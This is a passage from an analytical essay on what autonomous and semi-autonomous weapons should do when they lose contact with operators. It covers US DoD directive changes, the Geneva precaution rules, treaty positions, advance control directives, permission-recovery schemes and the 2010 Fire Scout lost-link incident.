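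Making the software detect a target where there isn't one is more dangerous than hiding a real target, which usually causes only a missed strike. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition programs labeled patterns as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, though the patterns looked to people like static or wavy lines. The programs were generally about as good as people at identifying objects, but they made mistakes no person would, so an operator would have had trouble predicting what might cause them.

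Supervision limits how often an enemy can use the same trick. An operator who watches a drone attack a decoy can warn the other crews and stop the next launch. If the weapons are out of contact, the trick may work on all of them, and the army might take days to realise that anything is wrong.

One argument for deliberately cutting the link is that an enemy could not then use it to take over the weapon. Scharre replies that malicious software can still get in by other means, such as during maintenance, and that the owner would then have no way to regain control. He expects keeping the link to be less risky in most cases. This seems right for a reusable drone with many missiles, but it is less obvious for a small munition in the last few seconds of its flight, when there is little left for an operator to control.

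### When a weapon shuts out its own side

A malfunctioning weapon can cause serious problems without hitting anyone. Scharre, crediting the UN disarmament researcher John Borrie, compares a weapon that no longer responds to a "mad guard dog". The weapon's owners have to stay out of the area too.

Suppose an armed ground vehicle guarding a road junction stops responding to its operators. From a distance, they cannot tell whether only its antenna is broken or its targeting software has failed too. They have to send supply trucks another way or destroy their own vehicle, and an ambulance crew that doesn't know about the lost contact may drive up to it.

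The weapon's reach determines how large an area has to be closed, and its endurance determines for how long. If a loitering munition has an hour of battery left, the closure will end in an hour. A parked ground vehicle that draws power only when it moves or fires could block the junction for days. A weapon that reliably disengages when it loses contact is much less of a problem, but only if its own side trusts that it has disengaged.

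### Can a person stop the damage?

A person helps most when the weapon's information is wrong and the person has time to notice. In April 1999, an American aircrew over Serbia launched a weapon at coordinates for a mobile radar and steered it remotely, using the view from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and an outline in it looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the weapon steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. If the link had failed in those last 12 seconds, the weapon might well have hit the church.

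The Patriot cases are less reassuring because operators took part in the mistake both times. Scharre argues that they still limited the harm, because they could stop the battery once they knew something was wrong. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down more friendly aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado incident could easily have occurred again. After that incident the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing, which guarded against a repeat but did not prevent a second shootdown nine days later that had different causes.

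A human supervisor is a safeguard only if they have time to react. ARI argues that supervisors under pressure tend to trust the machine and approve whatever it proposes. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds may be too short, given that the officer over Serbia used nine of his last 12 seconds. For a weapon out of contact, it matters more what the software does when nobody answers. If the link is dead, a weapon that attacks unless someone objects can go ahead, while one that needs approval cannot.

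Regaining contact doesn't immediately restore an operator's good judgment. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take over. The aircraft was still flyable, but they misread what it was doing, and all 228 people on board died. An operator who regains contact with a drone after 20 minutes could be just as confused, so the drone should probably not resume its attacks as soon as the link recovers.

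Humans also make mistakes. Ukrainian soldiers sometimes shoot down or jam their own side's drones, or cut their control cables, either by accident or to avoid taking a chance, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони* ("Ukrainian fighters are destroying their own drones in the chaos of war"). A Ukrainian drone company executive calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. This somewhat weakens Scharre's point that people make varied mistakes, because frightened soldiers who all follow the rule "if in doubt, shoot it down" will make the same mistake many times. Even so, a nearby unit can usually tell them to stop.

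Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot check what it will hit. Being able to abort a strike on a bus is an improvement, but a shell lands within a minute or two of firing, close to where somebody aimed it. AI's advantage is clearest when the software checks a target that a person has already chosen. Letting it search for hours adds opportunities for error that a shell doesn't have.

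The strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a difficult test of these arguments. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that experts attribute to a fully autonomous Russian drone. The Insider reports that the drone crashed because it failed to get around a building near its target, a gas station. That looks like a steering failure rather than software mistaking people for propane tanks. A pilot with a clear picture might have avoided the building, although human pilots crash too. People had also sent the drone to attack a gas station in a city, so much of the danger was there before any software failed.

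The drone's single warhead limited it to one mistake, but it was one of a group of about six. If they had all had the same steering fault, nobody who saw the first one crash could have turned the others away.

With no link, people may also never find out what their weapons did. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, and that nobody has so far reported any deaths from those attacks. This is only weak evidence that the drones are safe, because the people best placed to see a wrong strike would be on the other side of the front. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the manufacturer Aero Center, described an earlier test in 2024, in which ten quadcopters flew in a mode that let them attack without a video link or human control, according to *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* on the news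 aggregator Particle News. Later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck, which leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for.

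## What do law and military policy require when communications fail?

Neither American policy nor the law of armed conflict requires every weapon to stop when it loses contact with its operator. Both rely mainly on what people do before launch. Until 2023, the American rules also included a sentence about lost communications.

### The American rule on lost communications

From 2012 to 2023, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or became degraded, the weapons would not attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The rule covered, for example, a drone that fires missiles at targets its operator picks.

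The rule let a drone that had lost contact finish its attack on a truck the operator had already chosen. The drone could also fly home, circle or crash, as long as it did not pick another target. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets even when the link works. Senior officials could also approve a semi-autonomous weapon that did not meet the rule.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive omits that sentence. The change is easy to miss because officials presented the rewrite as modest. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the department that the core of the policy was the same. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, criticised several smaller wording changes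 in a detailed comparison of the two versions but did not discuss this one.

The 2023 directive keeps much of the old rule in another form. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip a special review by senior officials only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone that waits for orders while the link works, then searches for its own targets when the link fails, has such a mode and would need the review.

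The weak point is the word "intended". A drone that locks onto a truck, loses sight of it and switches to a similar one still counts as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended the switch. The 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent that switch when communications failed. Designers now have a weaker, general duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk.

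It can also be unclear which targets an operator has already chosen. In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator chose the formation, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it. The operator can look again and choose if the link works, but otherwise the software has to act on one interpretation or the other.

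Some weapons count as semi-autonomous partly because of how crews use them. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, Tan reports. If the drone's software requires that approval, the drone cannot attack after losing its link, because no approval arrives. If only the crew's procedures require it, the crew can no longer apply them once the link is lost.

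### The duty to end an engagement

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also complete their engagements within a time, an area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch, which dislikes much of the 2023 text, welcomed the added limits.

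A weapon that has lost its link cannot get operator input, so it must stop when it reaches its limits. Losing the link does not by itself require it to stop. When the loitering munition in the earlier example loses contact at 9:20, it is still within the time and area its commander set for hunting trucks, so it may continue. It must stop at noon, or earlier if the wind carries it away from the road.

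If a ceasefire begins at 11:00, the commander no longer intends any attack. The directive does not specify whether "intentions" means those at launch or at the moment of the strike. In practice, a weapon out of contact can follow only the commander's intentions at launch.

A commander could close this gap by including contact with the operator among the conditions. The 2023 text refers to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a rule to attack only while the operator is receiving a picture would presumably count as one. Losing the link would then trigger the duty to terminate. The directive allows commanders to set such a condition but does not require it.

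The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive adopts, contain the strongest wording against a weapon that nobody can recall. The "governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". It leaves open whether a person has to do this or the system can do it itself. It also does not help with a munition that is still flying over a road after a ceasefire, because that munition is behaving as its designers intended.

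### Approval instead of a ban

Neither of these rules stops the United States from fielding an autonomous weapon that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with its operators. For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development, and requires approval again before it enters service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design can stay within limits on time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

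The directive does not require a human in the loop either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan points out that this does not mean constant control. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. A commander could exercise all the judgment before launch, by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

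Pentagon officials describe current practice in stricter terms. In June 2026, one said in a statement that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department could change this practice without revising the directive.

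Operator-supervised defensive weapons do not need the senior review if they select only objects as targets and protect bases, crewed platforms or, since 2023, remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. The 2023 version also allows a weapon that defends a base to be located elsewhere and work over a network. A network failure could leave such a weapon unsupervised, unlike a Phalanx gun with a crew on the same ship. A remote gun that kept firing after losing its network would not obviously count as operator-supervised, because nobody could end its engagements, so it might need the review.

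The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver removes the reviewers' checks, but not the general duty to end an engagement that goes beyond its limits. The 2012 version of the directive exempted the reviewers' legal check from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exemption, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon it covers.

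Almost no public evidence shows how reviewers treat a weapon that keeps operating after losing contact. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in January 2023 an official would not tell civil society groups whether any had been through it, according to Human Rights Watch. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has used armed drones for years.

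### Proposals to change American policy in 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on September 3, and no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the version to consult.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum tells the military to adopt AI faster but also acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. The White House said it would ensure that AI systems in service are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026). If "steerable" meant that a person must be able to redirect a weapon throughout its mission, the new policy would be much stricter than the old one. The word more likely describes how well an AI system follows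 instructions in general, which a weapon can do without a communications link.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no outside entity can, without prior approval, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement would not help against jamming, but it could matter if a satellite company cut off American drones, as happened to Ukraine's, and the government counted the satellite link as part of the AI system.

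The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces choose what to attack, in April 2026. The revision, which NDTV describes as unpublished but not classified, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It also says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while recognising that this raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. Human monitoring requires a working link, so only completely autonomous systems would suit a war with heavy jamming, but the doctrine's statements about future warfare do not approve any particular weapon.

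Tan thinks the directive needs clearer definitions more than new principles, starting with how closely an operator must define a group of targets. Restoring the 2012 sentence would also be a small change that would give designers a clear answer for semi-autonomous drones.

Congress does not appear to have passed any law on what an autonomous weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator. Existing statutes require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A Senate panel has backed further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

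The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would also authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to run tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that only the Senate's version contained that measure in early October. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth separately ordered officials to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. A single command might write the joint doctrine that American forces lack, including a standard approach to lost links, but creating the command would not determine what that approach should be.

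### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions both before an attack and after it has begun. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they feasibly can. Attackers must then cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

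The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this body of law, regards the duty to cancel an attack as customary, meaning that it also binds countries outside the treaty. The customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

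The American officer who steered his weapon away from a church in Serbia in 1999 faced this kind of situation. If his video had failed before the steeple came into view, he would not have learned of any new reason to turn the weapon away, and he could not have steered it even if he had.

A commander may have reasons to stop an attack even when the law does not require it. The duty to stop applies when a civilian bus pulls up beside a targeted truck, but not when the truck has become more useful intact because it may lead to an ammunition store. A ceasefire can create its own legal obligations, but a military truck remains a military target after the two sides sign one.

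Lawyers disagree about what "becomes apparent" means for a weapon that has lost its link, because the clause does not identify who has to notice. The commander cannot see the target, and the weapon's software may not recognise what is there even if the camera has a clear view.

### Can limits set before launch replace a recall?

The argument that weapons can lawfully continue after losing contact starts from ordinary artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, and the law has never banned shells on that ground. It requires only what is feasible, which governments generally take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. On this view, a commander who cannot recall a weapon breaks no duty by failing to recall it. The commander must instead meet the law's requirements before launch, when deciding what the weapon may attack, where it may attack, and when it must stop. A munition that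 searches for 15 minutes over a road with no civilian traffic might comply more easily than a shell fired into a town.

But little can change in the minute or two before a shell lands, whereas a munition may search for three hours. At the invented rate used earlier for out-of-date orders, one cancelling event every ten hours on average, the chance of such an event is about 2.5 percent in 15 minutes and 26 percent in three hours. The duty to cancel exists because facts change during an attack. If commanders could avoid that duty by choosing a weapon that cannot receive a recall, the law would give them a reason not to monitor the attack.

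A commander who expects jamming knows before launch that the weapon is likely to lose contact. That should affect the choice of weapon and the limits on it, and the commander also cannot treat the lost link as bad luck. This seems to be the best answer to the comparison with artillery, because some weapons cannot be called back, but the attacker must still plan for that.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole three-hour search is a single attack, the commander can weigh the likely civilian harm once, for the entire stretch of road. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to weigh the harm for each truck, which no human can do after 9:20.

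Software on the weapon might carry out part of the duty, for example by breaking off the attack when it detects a red cross on a roof or people standing near a truck. It would have much more trouble deciding whether harm is excessive, because that depends on how much the truck matters to the wider battle, which can change while the weapon is out of contact. A commander can replace this judgment with a cautious rule, such as never attacking when anyone is visible on foot near the target. The rule will sometimes spare targets that the weapon could lawfully have attacked, but many commanders could accept that.

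Limits set in advance are therefore a good argument for allowing target lock and short searches in places where civilians are unlikely to appear, but a poor argument for allowing long searches in populated areas. No court appears to have decided where the legal limit lies. Tan adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones in the tank example attacked unlawfully after the formation scattered.

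### What the Red Cross, campaigners and governments want

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The limits would still apply after a lost link, but operators could no longer supervise the weapon, so the ICRC treats advance limits as necessary but not as a full substitute for a recall.

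Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". It objects to the American preference for the word "judgment", arguing that "control" is better because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act that prevents harm. The distinction matters a great deal when a link fails, because a commander can exercise judgment in the morning about a strike in the afternoon, but physical control is much harder to exercise in advance.

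China's 2018 position paper listed five features of the weapons it would ban: nobody can terminate them once they have started, they are lethal, they work without human intervention for the whole task, they have indiscriminate effects, and they learn to go beyond what people expect. If a weapon has to have all five, the ban would cover very few weapons. A munition that switched itself off after an hour would probably escape it, even if nobody could communicate with it during that hour.

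Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Austria wants a binding treaty and has led resolutions on the subject in the UN General Assembly. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies proposed rules that relied heavily on limits set in advance, including mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself.

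The table shows how some of these rules and proposals would apply to a weapon that has lost contact. The entries for the proposals are interpretations, because none of the proposals was written mainly about lost contact.

| Rule or proposal | May it finish an attack on a target a person chose? | May it find and attack new targets? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Yes | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, normally no; autonomous weapons, yes with approval |
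| US directive, 2023 | Yes | Yes, with senior approval or a waiver where the rules require one |
| ICRC | Probably | Not people; objects only within strict limits, and preferably not without supervision |
| Human Rights Watch | Probably | Not people; objects only if humans keep meaningful control |
| China, 2018 | Yes | Probably, unless nobody can end the attack and the other four features are present |

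### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group has met in Geneva since 2017 and has worked on a draft text that includes measures such as limits on how long and over what area the weapons can operate. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a binding instrument. But the group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Two months later, the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed with 156 votes in favour.

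The group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish its work, and the UN had separately called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Tan wrote that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan's account predates both the group's last scheduled session, at the end of August, and the review conference, so it does not cover how the talks ended. Any new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it.

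Countries would also have trouble checking whether others were following a rule about lost links. A 2021 UN report described possible attacks on supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, flying without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, according to Tan, but its manufacturer disputes this. From the ground, a drone finishing an attack on a target a person chose after losing its link looks much the same as one that found the target itself.

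## How can a weapon be told in advance what to do?

Neither the law nor American policy requires every weapon to stop when it loses contact, so what a weapon does then depends heavily on the instructions people load before launch. Those instructions can include more options than "stop" or "continue". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives examples of what a machine might do when its software detects a problem: briefly correct its course, carry on at reduced speed, pause in a safe state, or abort and return to where it started. A weapon can also disengage and carry on with its other tasks.

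### Control measures with and without a link

Thurnher thought the law would allow autonomous weapons in most circumstances, but he wanted commanders to add their own control measures. In his view, they should build the rules of engagement into the software and enter any changes quickly. If a weapon cannot be updated while deployed, they should be able to recall and reprogram it. He wanted commanders to use these weapons where few civilians are at risk, and mostly in wars against a declared enemy force. He also wanted them to be able to shut the weapon down at once, and to set triggers that refer the decision to a human before an attack, for example when expected civilian harm exceeds a preset limit.

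About half of these measures fail when the link does.

| Control measure | What happens without a link |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement loaded before launch | They still apply, but may be out of date |
| Changes to those rules | They cannot reach the weapon |
| Recall or shutdown on command | It fails |
| Limits on place | They still apply, as long as the weapon knows where it is |
| Limits on the type of conflict | They still apply, because commanders settle this before launch |
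| Triggers for asking a human | The weapon can ask, but nobody answers |

The triggers are therefore useful only if the software treats silence as a refusal.

The limit on the type of conflict matters more when a weapon has lost contact with its operator. In a war between armies, soldiers may attack an enemy tank because of what it is. In a counterinsurgency, they often have to judge what a person is doing, such as whether a man with a rifle is about to fire it or is guarding his goats. Thurnher expected this judgment to be much harder for machines, and an operator cannot make it for a weapon that is out of contact.

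He suggests using autonomous weapons underwater, where there are few civilians to hit, but he also expects undersea machines to be the hardest to keep up to date, because some have no regular contact with headquarters. An order to stop may therefore take much longer to reach them.

The US military has relied on preset limits before. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, gives examples including CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979. It was designed to listen for submarines, ignore surface ships, and release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Friendly submarines would know where the mines were and stay away. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because the mine's location and narrow choice of target limited what it could attack.

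The Pentagon was less comfortable with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles, attacking only objects that matched a stored library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work says that leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. He adds that a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities. LOCAAS had limits on target, area and time, but officials did not think these were enough. Their decision does not show how the weapon would have behaved in combat.

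### A directive signed in advance

Commanders could also write down, before launch, everything they want a weapon to do while they cannot reach it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes this in the chapter *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives*. Devitt bases the idea on advance care directives, which patients sign to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. An advance control directive would govern a machine for a set period in which people cannot intervene.

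Devitt lists nine things that such a directive might contain:

- a description of the machine, including its range, sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is meant for
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- what to do if the machine is damaged, and how to get it back
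- what records it must keep for people to examine afterwards

For the munition that searches a road for trucks until noon, the mission limits would cover the stretch of road, the kind of truck and the time. The commander's attitude to risk would be harder to specify. A commander might decide that missing five military trucks is better than hitting one bus, and engineers would have to turn that preference into a minimum confidence level the software must reach before it attacks.

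Devitt thinks the commander who signs the directive needs to know the machine intimately, while senior commanders need at least a good summary and should accept ultimate responsibility for using it. The directive would separate functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, so investigators could trace a wrong attack to one or the other. Devitt compares the signature to a patient's informed consent. If the commander gets only part of the relevant information, the signature means much less.

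To prepare, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and people who know the operation. They would slow the simulation down for a fast weapon so they could follow each decision, and speed it up for a slow machine, such as an underwater drone that does almost nothing for days, so they would keep paying attention.

This is a good way to find out who approved what, but it is less clear that it would produce better attacks. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence from medicine that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can imagine the choices they will face. Devitt answers that commanders can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for properly.

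Another weakness of the comparison is that doctors and relatives at the bedside can see when a medical directive does not fit the case. A weapon out of contact has to apply its directive itself, with no one to notice a situation that nobody considered when writing it. A directive for a weapon should therefore probably be much narrower than one for a patient. Devitt leaves the limits to each country and does not endorse any particular use of autonomous weapons.

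### Commander's intent for machines

Soldiers who lose contact fall back on their commander's intent. In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Corbett (2025) proposes giving drones a version of it. Corbett is a US Army intelligence officer who leads a research team at West Point. Under his proposal, a commander would specify the end state (the situation that should exist when the mission is over) and the key tasks needed to reach it. Planners could also load the known positions of friendly forces and a ranked list of targets.

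He illustrates the idea with a fictional reconnaissance mission. Jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, and the drone falls back on its key tasks. It visits a series of areas where planners expect to find enemy equipment, compares what its camera sees with the target list, and works out the coordinates of anything that matches. It then flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator if necessary, until it can send its report and receive a new task. Artillery may then attack the target, but the drone does not attack anything itself.

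This is a sensible use of a drone that has lost contact, because people then decide what to do with the information. It suits reconnaissance better than attack, since the drone can regain contact before anyone has to make an irreversible decision. However, the flight home could lead an enemy to the operator.

Corbett also gives the machine only part of what soldiers mean by intent. He chooses key tasks because they translate most easily into instructions. In the earlier example of the patrol and the bridge, a drone given only the key task would have destroyed the bridge even after the tanks had crossed. Planners could add a condition, such as attacking only if the tanks are still on the far side, but they would need a separate condition for every other change that might defeat the purpose.

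Hepworth and colleagues also reached a mixed conclusion when they compared the principles of mission command with what machines can do. For several principles, their answer was "yes and no", depending on the machine's role and the people it works with.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, are more doubtful. They argue that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or judge the moral weight of their actions. They would give machines more freedom to collect and classify information, but would require a human to evaluate and approve every choice of target and to be able to intervene immediately. A weapon that has lost its link cannot meet that requirement, so under their model it would have to stop choosing targets. Corbett's reconnaissance drone comes much closer to what they want, because people still decide whether to attack.

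Corbett says the necessary technologies exist separately but that no single military drone combines them. Researchers have shown that software can extract tasks from written statements of intent, though they have done little of this work with military orders.

### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

A directive or a statement of intent is fixed at launch, but the quality of a weapon's information rises and falls during the flight. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may take at a given moment without new human input. Most people would agree that this set should shrink when the link fails or the navigation becomes unreliable, but Oktenli asks what should happen when they recover.

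Oktenli wants a weapon to lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. If each permission returned as soon as its condition was met again, an intermittent link would make the weapon switch repeatedly between being allowed and forbidden to attack, which Oktenli thinks is dangerous. Engineers prevent similar switching with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for turning something on and off. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20.

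His process begins before the mission, when planners list the evidence that each action requires. Navigating might need only a rough position. Attacking might need a precise one, a clear view of the target, agreement between different sensors, and contact with an operator. If a required piece of evidence fails, the weapon immediately loses permission for that action. To regain it, the weapon needs one or more of three things: evidence that has stayed good for some time, confirmation from an independent source, or new input from an operator.

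The recovered permission is valid only for the evidence it was based on. If the weapon starts tracking a different truck, or its position estimate changes before it attacks, the permission no longer applies. Finally, testers try to trick the weapon into recovering its permissions too early.

The table applies this process to the munition over the road, using invented times and thresholds. In this version, planners let the munition choose trucks only while an operator is watching. If it loses contact, it has two minutes to finish an attack the operator has already ordered.

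| Situation | Navigate and observe | Finish an attack on a truck the operator chose | Choose a truck and attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, link good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9:20, link lost | Yes | Yes, until 9:22 | No |
| 9:21, navigation doubtful too | Yes, while moving to a waiting area | No | No |
| 9:24, link back for four seconds | Yes, and it sends a status report | No | No |
| 9:30, link steady for a minute, position confirmed by a second source, operator approves | Yes | Yes, if the operator chooses the truck again | Yes |

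At 9:20, the munition is no longer allowed to select trucks, because nobody could call it off. At 9:21, it can no longer reliably determine whether a truck is on the permitted stretch of road, so it also loses permission to finish an attack. The four seconds of contact at 9:24 are too short for an operator to understand the picture. If the munition regained all its permissions then, it could begin an attack before anyone had looked. At 9:30, the operator has to choose the truck again because the earlier choice was based on a picture that is now ten minutes old.

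A ceasefire at 11:00 would be much less of a problem for this munition than for the one in the original example. If this munition were still out of contact by then, it would have stopped selecting trucks as targets more than an hour and a half earlier.

Oktenli would standardise the recovery process but let mission planners set the numbers, rather than impose one rule on every weapon. A short-range defence facing many incoming missiles may not have a minute to wait, while a munition near civilians might reasonably have to wait for an operator every time.

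### Could an enemy create a safe area by jamming?

If a weapon stops attacking whenever its information gets worse, an enemy can protect its trucks by jamming continuously and parking them within the jammer's range. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that leaving all the permissions in place would not defeat the jamming. The weapon would still have poor information but would be allowed to attack based on it.

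He also thinks the weapon could still usefully navigate, observe, track a target, relay messages or return to a set area. It might be allowed to attack some classes of target if several of its own sensors agreed, but need outside confirmation for others. A commander might keep missile launchers on the target list, because few civilian vehicles look like them, and remove trucks.

The reply is reasonable, but it still leaves the area safe for trucks, though not for missile launchers. The commander may or may not find that acceptable. If trucks are the main target, a munition that can only watch them while it is jammed has lost most of its value, unless it can carry its observations to someone who can act on them.

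Onboard sensors also cannot detect a change of orders, however closely their readings of the target agree. Any class of target that the weapon may still attack after losing contact therefore needs a time limit as well, and the limit should depend on how quickly the commander expects orders to change.

Slow recovery has a drawback too, because it lets an enemy keep the weapon from attacking without jamming continuously. If interference leaves the link clear for five seconds in every thirty, a weapon that regains its permissions immediately would be free to attack twice a minute, at moments the enemy can influence. Oktenli is right that this gives the enemy a new kind of control. A weapon that needs a full minute of good contact would never regain its permissions under the same interference, which prevents the manipulation but also stops the weapon from attacking. Oktenli notes that intermittent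 interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He uses this as an argument for slow recovery, but it is also a reason to expect enemies to exploit slow recovery.

Setting the length of the wait therefore involves a trade-off, because a short wait lets the weapon attack on weak evidence and a long one lets the enemy keep it idle with little effort. For a weapon that hunts trucks near a town, waiting too long is usually more acceptable than attacking on weak evidence.

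### The Fire Scout near Washington

All these schemes assume that a weapon will carry out its instructions when the link fails. On August 2, 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than 3,000 pounds, failed to do so on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have returned to the airfield and landed. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that a Navy spokesman told the New York Times, "That did not happen as planned."

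The Navy helicopter instead flew 23 miles north or northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to a Navy captain's statement reported by The Register (2010). It was still about 40 miles from the city, according to NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) says it was out of control for about 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) says roughly 30 and adds that it was apparently unarmed. Operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, which suggests that at least part of the communications fault was on the ground.

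The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures, and wrote a modification to correct it. It grounded the Fire Scouts and moved the flights to Yuma, Arizona, where it planned to resume them on September 20, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010).

FlightGlobal reports that the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but most of those hours would have provided little evidence about the lost-link software, which runs only when the link is lost. The RQ-170 that came down in Iran in 2011 also failed to fly home as programmed, although the cause is disputed.

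The case also supports keeping the software that authorizes attacks separate from the rest of the flight software. If a fault sends an armed helicopter the wrong way, a small independent program could still stop it from firing. *Safety Case Templates* gives a related worked example in which the software that responds to faults is conventional, so engineers can check it with established methods even if the system it protects relies on machine learning.

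### What tests would have to show

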